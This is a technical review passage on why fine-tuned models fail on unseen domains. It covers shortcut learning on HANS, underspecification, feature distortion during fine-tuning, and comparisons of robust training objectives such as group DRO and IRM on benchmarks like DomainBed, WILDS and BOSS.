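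The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The best, a pretrained transformer called BERT, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right where the shortcut works, but most of their scores were below 10% where it fails. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

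BERT probably had the information it needed, since earlier tests had found the same pretrained model good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the examples in MNLI had not made clear how this information bears on inference.

A model can use the overlap shortcut and still have almost perfect training accuracy on MNLI. Among the 392,702 training examples, the shortcut gives the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. If two rules give different answers on a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, their training error rates can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A model that used the shortcut on these examples and labelled all the others correctly would differ from a perfectly accurate model only on the 261, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.07%.

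Even those 261 examples are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. If no training example separates the shortcut from the intended rule, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and more data of the same kind won't help.

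McCoy and colleagues trained BERT with 30,000 additional examples that had the same structure as HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. So the model could learn the distinction, and the original training data were a large part of the problem.

BERT could also have memorised the new templates, so a repeat of the experiment left some sentence types out of the training data. BERT did well on some of the missing types, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The added data still contained many passive sentences with the opposite label, so BERT may have swapped one shortcut for another by learning to label every passive sentence as non-entailment. This repair also requires the team to know the original shortcut in advance.

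### When the in-domain score can't choose between rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may behave very differently on other domains. Arbitrary details, such as the random initial parameters, can affect which model a team gets.

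They distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut improves the in-domain score. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may carry information that isn't visible in the skin, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use them, even though new patients won't have any. Every well-trained model should then have the same fault, whereas a fault caused by underspecification should vary from one training run to the next.

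McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object they scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. MNLI scores are therefore almost no help in identifying which models do better on these pairs.

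Other faults hardly varied between runs. When the premise was passive and the shortcut gave the wrong answer, no model scored above 4%. Since all 100 models share this fault, something common to all the runs, such as MNLI or BERT's pretraining, must have favoured it. HANS therefore seems to contain both kinds of failure, and training several models and choosing between them could help only with the faults that vary.

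*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models among these 100 that rely on word overlap and those that use sentence structure lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. More training on the same data is therefore unlikely to turn one type into the other.

Newer, larger models than BERT also have trouble with HANS. The OPT and OLMo2 models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned averaged between 51% and 67% on it, where guessing would score 50%. But they were trained on only 128 examples, so they may not have learned the task well.

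### Sentence structure as a sign of the domain

A shortcut can also link a sentence's grammatical form to its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech, so a fact about a country always had one sentence pattern and a fact about a genre had another.

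The models completed 90% to 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the type of fact. This held even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer. When they put the same facts into a pattern from another domain, accuracy fell by 37 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest.

A model can answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". This is an extreme case, since the fine-tuned models gave the expected answer at most 27% of the time when the patterns were filled with random words.

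The researchers designed the data to link patterns to domains, so these results show that models can learn such a link, but not how common it is in ordinary data. They also tested models without this fine-tuning. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% when the instruction used synonyms within the usual pattern and 48% when it used a pattern from another domain. Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop, but it scored only 33% in both cases.

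### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's accuracy on new domains by changing good features the model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new output layer.

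Their mathematical argument uses a model with two linear layers. A matrix $B$, which comes from pretraining, turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$. The output layer is a vector $v$, which turns those features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. For a training example with the correct answer $y$, the loss is $(v^\top Bx-y)^2$, and one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $B$ by

$$\Delta B = -2\eta\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v x^\top$$

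If a direction $u$ appears in the target domain but is orthogonal to every source example $x$, then $x^\top u=0$ and $\Delta B\,u=0$, so fine-tuning never changes the features in that direction. It does change the features for the source examples, because a random output layer makes large errors at first. The output layer then adjusts to these changed features, so it does not match the unchanged ones.

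A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1+2x_2$ and pretraining has produced the single feature $x_1+x_2$. This feature is perfect, since the output layer only has to multiply it by 2. Every source example has $x_2=0$, and the output weight starts at zero. With very small training steps, the methods end up here:

| Method | Output weight | Feature weight on $x_1$ | Feature weight on $x_2$ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
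| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Full fine-tuning fits the source data by increasing both the output weight and the feature weight on $x_1$. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so the prediction for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. If linear probing has already set the output weight to 2, the source error is zero and full fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

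Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version. If the pretrained features are perfect and the target contains directions missing from the source, then under mild conditions linear probing has no error on the target, while full fine-tuning from a random output layer has some error there throughout training. Stopping early therefore can't eliminate this error. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing in-domain because it can adjust the features to the source.

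### Training the output layer first

The theory suggests a remedy, which is to train the output layer alone and then fine-tune the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested it on image classification, with six in-domain datasets and ten from new domains. The average accuracies were:

| Method | In-domain | New domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
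| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The remedy improved accuracy on new domains by almost ten points over full fine-tuning, with about the same computation. Full fine-tuning was still less accurate than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%) when the researchers used target data to decide when to stop training.

The exceptions also fit the theory. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten new datasets, both designed to reproduce the source dataset closely. It also beat linear probing on one of the other datasets, by 71% to 66%, but only with a weaker pretrained model.

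Direct measurements of the features are less convincing evidence for the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that source features move further, but the difference was only 13%. Training the output layer first reduced both distances by a factor of nearly 20, so it may help partly by keeping the whole model close to its pretrained state, and not only by preventing a mismatch between source and target features.

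All these experiments used images, and the argument applies less directly to language models because they can often reuse their pretrained output layer. For example, a team can classify a review by adding "This product is" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. The pretrained output layer already works with the model's features, so the initial errors are likely to be smaller and training is likely to change the features less.

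Boglioni and colleagues fine-tune their models in this way, and they point out that their results aren't directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues. Features can still shift whenever the model makes errors on the source, but there is no random output layer, which the argument depends on. The 100 BERT models did have random output layers, so distortion may have contributed to their failures on HANS.

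### Planning in domains the model never saw

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) reports a much larger failure on problems written in PDDL, a formal language for planning. Each planning domain defines a set of actions and the conditions for using them. In a delivery domain, for example, a truck can carry a package only after someone has loaded it. Each problem gives a starting state and a goal, and the model has to write a list of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A program called VAL then checks whether the plan works.

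The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 40,000 solved problems from ten domains, and kept a fifth of the problems for validation. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

They then tried three changes to the training. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on five of the ten training domains, on average across all ten, and on the unseen domains.

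| Domain | Original training | Renamed symbols | Compact plans | Verifier's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming replaced meaningful names such as "drive" with arbitrary symbols such as "a_0", which were consistent within a problem but changed between problems. Most of the resulting 11.5-point fall in the average, which Belcamino and colleagues take as evidence that the model relies on names, comes from the Maintenance domain. The average of the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%.

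This change applied to both the training and the test problems, so the experiment measures how well a model can learn without meaningful names, not what happens when the names change after training. The change also removed both the meanings of the names and their consistency between problems, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The compact format removed step numbers and brackets from the plans but kept the actions. Most of the loss was again in one domain, Blocksworld, which fell from 90% to 4%, while the average of the other nine fell from 82.1% to 79.8%. Formatting can evidently matter a great deal, but this was a single training run, and Blocksworld scores are unstable. Under the original training, they were 96%, 50% and 90% after successive passes through the data.

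To test the verifier's reward, the researchers started from a model that had made one pass through the compact data. The model generated several plans for each problem, and VAL checked them to determine the reward. A plan that reached the goal earned 1 point, even if it looked nothing like the reference plan. This brought Blocksworld back to 92% and the average to 78.1%, but the model still solved nothing in the unseen domains, so copying reference plans is probably not the only obstacle. The model may have kept patterns from its first pass, and all its rewards came from the same ten domains.

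In its failed plans for Rover and Briefcase, the model wrote correct PDDL and mostly used actions that the rules allowed, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had learned something general about how actions work, but not how to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

This fits the idea that the model memorised a way of solving each training domain, but the study doesn't prove it. Belcamino and colleagues give no score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning damaged an existing ability or failed to create one. They didn't train a model on Rover or Briefcase, so the target drop can't be calculated. That matters because some domains are hard even with training, as the 16% on Satellite shows. They also didn't vary the number of training domains, which would be the most direct test of whether ten are too few.

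The result is also weak evidence about larger models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave leading models 360 newly generated problems from eight domains, without fine-tuning. Each prompt included two solved examples from other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, including 16 of the 45 from the Rovers domain. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

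Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains despite the new names, so they were probably in its pretraining data. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the new names, which suggests that recognition doesn't explain most of its success. However, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that names designed to mislead a model reduce its success far more than random ones.

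### Data variety and model family in phishing detection

If models memorise the patterns of one domain, training on several should help. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They used LoRA to fine-tune compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to label emails as spam or legitimate.

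One version of each model was trained only on Enron, a collection of company emails from the early 2000s. The other was trained on Enron plus the more varied SpamAssassin collection and a set of phishing emails from around 2020. The table gives F1 scores before and after fine-tuning, with each version tested on held-out emails from its own training sources.

| Model | Enron, before | Enron, after | All three, before | All three, after |
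| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that varied training data help some architectures but not others. Gemma did best when trained on all three sources, while Llama scored lower than when trained on Enron alone. But these scores come from different tests, and the combined test may be harder for Llama. A fair comparison would test both versions of Llama on the same emails.

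These scores also don't measure domain generalisation, because each version was tested on sources it had trained on. Gemma had trained on Enron, so its score of 0.60 there can't be a failure to generalise to a new domain. Measuring generalisation would require testing on a source left out of training.

The results suggest that the benefit of fine-tuning on a given mixture depends on the model. After fine-tuning, Gemma's score on the combined emails rose by 0.41 and Llama's by only 0.07. This could be due to differences in the models' architecture, size or pretraining data. With only one reported score per model, it is also possible that Llama's training went badly.

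The labels are also in doubt. When the researchers checked them with the Gemma model trained on all three sources, its confident predictions contradicted 18% of them. That is hard to reconcile with the model's 91% accuracy on the combined test, which implies that its predictions differ from only about 9% of the labels. The researchers did find some clear labelling errors by hand, including an advance-fee scam marked as legitimate.

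### How far the phishing study explains its failures

Bobe and colleagues used SHAP to find out why the Gemma model made mistakes. SHAP estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by averaging the change in the prediction when the word is added to different combinations of the other words. In a security newsletter that the dataset labels as spam, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the model towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which pushed it towards "spam".

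They conclude from examples like this that the model learned from Enron to treat a formal, corporate style as a sign of legitimacy, and that this caused its main errors. SHAP supports the narrower claim that those words influenced that prediction. It doesn't show that the model learned this from Enron, especially as it had also trained on SpamAssassin and the newer phishing emails. The researchers could test their explanation by rewriting the same emails less formally, or by retraining the model without Enron's formal messages. They examined only a few emails and one model, and say other models would probably show different faults.

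They also compared where each attention head attends in a legitimate email and in a copy with one suspicious feature added. One head linked the word "here" to a numerical web address, and they named it a "Suspicious Link Detector". They describe this as a direct causal link between a component and a security feature, and say it confirms that fine-tuning creates specialised detectors.

The attention pattern shows where the head reads from, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. The comparison is between two emails, not between the original and fine-tuned models, so the head may also have behaved the same way before fine-tuning. Supporting the causal claim would require ablating the head and checking whether the model then misses more emails with suspicious links.

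## Do training methods built for domain generalisation beat ordinary training?

Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to stop models from learning shortcuts by changing the quantity that training minimises. The largest comparisons found that, on unseen domains, these methods do about as well as careful ordinary training, and sometimes worse. The methods have helped more when a model does badly on one group of texts despite having trained on every group it will meet.

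### What each method minimises

Suppose a team has labelled data from several training domains. Let $L_d$ be the model's average loss on domain $d$.

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training examples. If the domains are equally large, this is the average of the $L_d$. ERM relies on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data.

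Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever domain is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_d L_d(\theta)$$

If the target is a mixture of the training domains, with shares $q_d$, the model's loss on it is $\sum_d q_d L_d$, which can't exceed the largest $L_d$. Group DRO therefore protects a model against any change in the proportions of known domains, but this guarantee doesn't cover a domain that isn't such a mixture.

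Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats the model as a body $\phi$, which turns a text into features, and an output layer $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The same output layer must be the best possible one in every domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_d L_d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} L_d(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } d$$

IRM relies on some features having the same relation to the label in every domain, including the target. The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so the usual version adds a penalty, $\lambda \lVert \nabla_w L_d \rVert^2$, for each domain. The gradient is large if that domain's loss would fall quickly if the output layer changed. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. The penalty only approximates the constraint, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports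 that it does not reliably produce invariant features.

Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the domain from the model's features. The layers that produce those features learn to make the label easy to predict and the domain hard to predict. The method relies on the assumption that features with the same distribution in every domain also have the same relation to the label.

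### One shortcut, four predictors

Suppose a team trains a sentiment classifier on equal numbers of reviews from two shopping sites, A and B. Half of each site's reviews are favourable. The classifier uses two clues, whether a review contains words of praise and whether it contains an exclamation mark. Checking for praise gives the right label 75% of the time on both sites. Checking for an exclamation mark is a shortcut that gives the right label 90% of the time on site A and 70% on site B. Among reviews with the same label, the two clues are independent.

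The table shows the probability each classifier gives to "favourable" for a review with words of praise, and its log loss on each site. Log loss is lower when the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability, and always answering 50% would give a log loss of 0.69. On the new site, customers mostly use exclamation marks to complain, so the shortcut is right only 10% of the time.

| Objective | Praise and "!" | Praise, no "!" | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on new site |
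| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92% | 43% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| Worst group | 88% | 56% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Invariant | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Domain-adversarial | 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.47 |

Ordinary training treats exclamation marks as 80% reliable, their average over the two sites. That makes them stronger evidence than words of praise, so the classifier follows them when the two conflict. Site B has the higher loss, so group DRO produces the classifier that is best for site B. This classifier treats exclamation marks as 70% reliable, so it follows the words of praise instead. The invariant classifier ignores exclamation marks because no single estimate of their reliability is right for both sites.

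The domain-adversarial result is the strangest, because the method can favour exclamation marks, the shortcut, over words of praise. Exclamation marks appear in exactly half of the reviews on each site, so they don't reveal the site on their own. Neither do words of praise, but the two clues together do, because they agree more often on site A. If the features must not reveal the site at all, the classifier can keep only one clue, and exclamation marks give the lower average loss. In practice the penalty is less strict, and a variant that compares the domains separately for each label would reject the shortcut. The basic method also has trouble with label shift, because if one site has a higher share of complaints, even a perfect prediction of the label reveals something about the site.

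The invariant classifier does best on the new site because the shortcut fails there. On a new site like A, it would do worst of the four. It also needs training domains where the shortcut's reliability differs. If exclamation marks were 90% reliable on both training sites, the invariant classifier would still use them.

### Invariant language modelling

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapted IRM to language models that predict masked words. Their model has one shared body and several output heads, one per training domain. (An output head is a final layer that turns features into word scores, and has nothing to do with attention heads.) With $n$ domains, the heads always predict together:

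$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e(\phi(x))\right)$$

Training alternates between domains. A batch from domain $e$ updates only the body and head $w_e$. If one head learns a pattern that holds only in its own domain, the joint prediction gets worse in the other domains, and their heads adjust to cancel the pattern's effect. A pattern that holds in every domain improves the prediction in all of them. The method adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

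Peyrard and colleagues continued the training of two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, in three experiments. In the first, the two domains were clean Wikipedia text and the same kind of article as raw HTML. They measured perplexity on the clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary training reduced DistilBERT's perplexity from 14.43 to 4.71 and invariant training reduced it to 4.43, so most of the improvement came from the extra data.

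The second experiment involved a known shortcut, the link between gendered words such as "he" and contexts such as "doctor". One domain was ordinary text, and in the other the researchers had swapped all the gendered words. Ordinary training removed the link well only when the two domains were nearly the same size. Invariant training did equally well when the swapped domain was a tenth the size of the ordinary one, so it needed far less altered text.

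Only the third experiment tested domain generalisation. The researchers trained on 11 domains of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and tested on nine others. These are the perplexities for DistilBERT:

| Training | Training domains | Unseen domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.02 | 31.52 |
| One head per domain, each predicting alone | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Several heads predicting together, all updated on every batch | 22.31 | 32.80 |
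| Invariant | 20.25 | 30.32 |

Invariant training reduced perplexity by 22% on the training domains but by only 4% on the unseen ones. The method is supposed to give up domain-specific patterns in exchange for stability, so the larger gain on the training domains suggests that some of the benefit has another cause. Across all their experiments, Peyrard and colleagues estimated a 0.74 probability that invariant training beats ordinary training. The probability was 0.72 for the model with several heads and no turn-taking, so averaging the heads may account for much of the advantage.

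### Choosing settings without target data

Most of these methods have settings that a team must choose, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$. Teams normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but in domain generalisation they have no held-out data from the target domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They compared three ways to do it:

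- **Training-domain validation** keeps the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It then keeps the settings with the best average.
- **Test-domain validation** uses data from the target itself. It isn't legitimate domain generalisation, but it shows roughly how much a better choice of settings could help.

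Tuning a robust method on validation data from the training domains can defeat its purpose. On held-out reviews from the two shopping sites, the ordinary classifier has an average loss of 0.42 and the invariant one 0.56, so a team choosing $\lambda$ by this loss would set it to zero and keep the shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this problem partly explains the disappointing results of many methods. Leaving one domain out for validation doesn't help with only two sites, because the method needs at least two training sites to detect that a shortcut's strength varies.

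Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and trained 45,900 networks. Each time, they hid one domain and trained on the others, trying 20 random settings per method. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains for each way of choosing settings. CORAL, a simpler relative of domain-adversarial training, matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

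| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one out | Test-domain validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

None of the nine methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

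The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is an artificial shortcut. IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% with test-domain validation, but they scored 51.8% and 52.0% with training-domain validation. So IRM can remove this shortcut, but only if the team has target data to choose the settings. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average under test-domain validation would be 1.8 points below ordinary training's.

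Any advantage of IRM may be hard to detect on DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of its datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. For example, a photograph and a cartoon of a dog are both labelled "dog". This is close to covariate shift, and one flexible model can fit all the domains. IRM is more useful when a feature strongly predicts the label but its relationship to the label changes between domains.

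The ranking has changed little in newer work. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports average accuracies across four domains of 78.6% for ordinary training, 79.1% for IRM, 77.9% for group DRO and 75.2% for domain-adversarial training.

### Text and code in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets, three of them text or code, with shifts that occur in real applications. Settings were chosen using labelled data from domains separate from both the training and test domains. This is fairer than using the test domains and more informative than using the training domains, but it requires more labelled data.

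In Amazon, the model predicts star ratings for reviewers it has never seen, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In Py150, the model completes Python code from new repositories and is scored on class and method names. In CivilComments, the model labels online comments as toxic or harmless. The score is its lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight demographic identities, such as "Muslim" or "female".

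| Dataset | Comparison score | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The comparison score is average accuracy over all reviewers for Amazon, average accuracy over all comments for CivilComments, and in-domain accuracy for Py150. On Amazon and Py150, the two datasets with unseen domains, all three special methods did worse than ordinary training, although the differences on Amazon were small.

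Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments is the best result for any of these methods on text. But the training data includes comments mentioning all eight identities, so this isn't domain generalisation. Ordinary training did badly on comments mentioning some identities because such comments are rare and the model associated the identity itself with toxicity. Group DRO gave those comments more weight during training.

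Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on CivilComments to their own implementation, which showed the model comments from the smaller groups more often. This resampling alone seems to have added about ten points. A team with labelled groups should therefore try resampling first, since it requires no new objective.

Koh and colleagues also left out of WILDS datasets where the shift did little harm, including one that tests sentiment classifiers on different categories of Amazon product. This agrees with the small average losses that Calderon and colleagues found for changes of topic. A better training objective can improve results only slightly when ordinary training loses so little.

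### BOSS and the comparison with prompted models

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built BOSS, a harder text benchmark that covers sentiment, toxicity, inference, recognising names and question answering. Each task has one dataset for training and three new ones for testing. The researchers chose the test datasets partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, so BOSS shows whether a method helps with severe shifts but overstates the typical drop in performance.

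They tested five general-purpose methods, none of which needs domain labels:

- EDA makes random edits to the words of training examples.
- FreeLB makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors during training.
- Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds difficult.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain.
- Ensembling combines the predictions of several models.

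BOSS did not test group DRO, IRM or domain-adversarial training, although it is often cited as evidence against robust training in general. The table gives averages of the reported scores for the methods that apply to all five tasks. The last two rows show older OpenAI models prompted with examples from the training dataset.

| Approach | Training datasets (5) | New datasets (15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
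| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.1 | 54.3 |
| FreeLB | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Focal loss | 87.9 | 53.8 |
| Label smoothing | 87.9 | 54.0 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | 67.8 | 58.2 |

FreeLB was the best of the five, with a gain of 0.9 points. Nearly half of that gain came from AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that the researchers altered with automated attacks. FreeLB should help most on this kind of data because it trains a model to resist small hostile changes. Ensembling lowered the average by more than ten points on the three tasks where it applied.

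It is unclear which size of model the baseline used. Yuan and colleagues say they used T5-base for most tasks, but their sentiment scores for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. If the baseline was larger than the models trained with robust methods, the comparison understates what those methods can do.

AdvCivil also shows that choosing a model by its in-domain score can fail. When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of their models, those with higher accuracy on the original comments had lower accuracy on AdvCivil. On most of the other new datasets, accuracy rose with in-domain accuracy.

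Prompted models did much better than any of the robust methods on the new datasets, and much worse on the training datasets. Their advantage on new datasets depended on the task. On DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.2 and the fine-tuned model 47.4, but the fine-tuned model was better at recognising names on all three new datasets. The prompted models were far larger and had much broader pretraining, so this comparison is weak evidence about training objectives. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the prompted models may have seen some of the test data.

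### The case for the special methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that a specialised method could beat ordinary training. Each method assumes that something specific stays the same across domains. A benchmark that averages over many kinds of shift will mostly test the method where that thing changes or doesn't matter. A fairer test would use a problem that fits the method's assumption.

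In the successes on such problems, the shortcut was known or suspected. In CivilComments, the suspected shortcut was the mention of an identity, the groups had labels, and the aim was to improve results for the worst group. In the experiment on gendered words, Peyrard and colleagues knew the shortcut and built a second domain that reversed it. Colored MNIST also has a known shortcut, although IRM still needed target data to choose its settings. Peyrard and colleagues also mention earlier work in which domain-adversarial training improved a language model's results on unseen domains, so the evidence on text isn't uniformly negative.

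Simpler remedies are also possible when the shortcut is known. McCoy and colleagues largely fixed BERT's reliance on word overlap by adding examples in which the shortcut fails, without changing the training objective. Invariant training's advantage in the gender experiment was that it needed fewer such examples. That could matter if the examples take a lot of work to write, but swapping gendered words takes very little.

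Group DRO can be worthwhile even if it does not help on new domains, since a company may care more about its worst-served customers than about the average. However, it usually makes the model worse on other groups. In the example of the two shopping sites, it reduces the loss on site B from 0.52 to 0.50 and raises the loss on site A from 0.31 to 0.37.

### Tests on generative models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small text models. Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that nobody had adapted IRM, group DRO or their close relatives to text-generating models fine-tuned with LoRA. Work on fine-tuning large models has instead focused mainly on methods that train few parameters, according to the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

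Researchers had already applied a different form of group DRO to large generative models when Cheng and colleagues wrote. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it in reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and updated the groups as it improved. One version gave more weight to groups with high loss. Another gave harder groups more attempts per problem without changing the average number of attempts.

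The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. Compared with the standard method, the first version raised this rate by a relative average of 10.6% and the second by 10.1%, so a rate of 50% would become about 55%. The result supports devoting more of the training to difficult problems. It doesn't show that a model trained on one subject will do better on another, because the problems were grouped by difficulty, not domain.

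Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, work with data sources such as coding, mathematics and safety examples. The source with the highest loss keeps changing as the model learns. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments it changed 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, so a fixed set of weights would soon be out of date. Measuring the loss on every source at every step would be expensive. Their method instead draws each batch from the source $k$ with the highest value of

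$$\hat{\mu}_k + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_k$ is a running average of the loss on source $k$, $N_k$ is a count of that source's batches that gives less weight to older ones, and $c$ controls how much the method explores. If a source goes unused for a while, $N_k$ shrinks and the second term grows until the method samples that source again. The method stores only a few extra numbers per source.

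Zang and colleagues proved that with $K$ sources and $T$ steps, the average gap between the model's worst-source loss and the best achievable one shrinks roughly in proportion to $(K/T)^{1/4}$. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but the loss of a language model isn't convex. They also report better results on the worst group, with negligible overhead, in experiments with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

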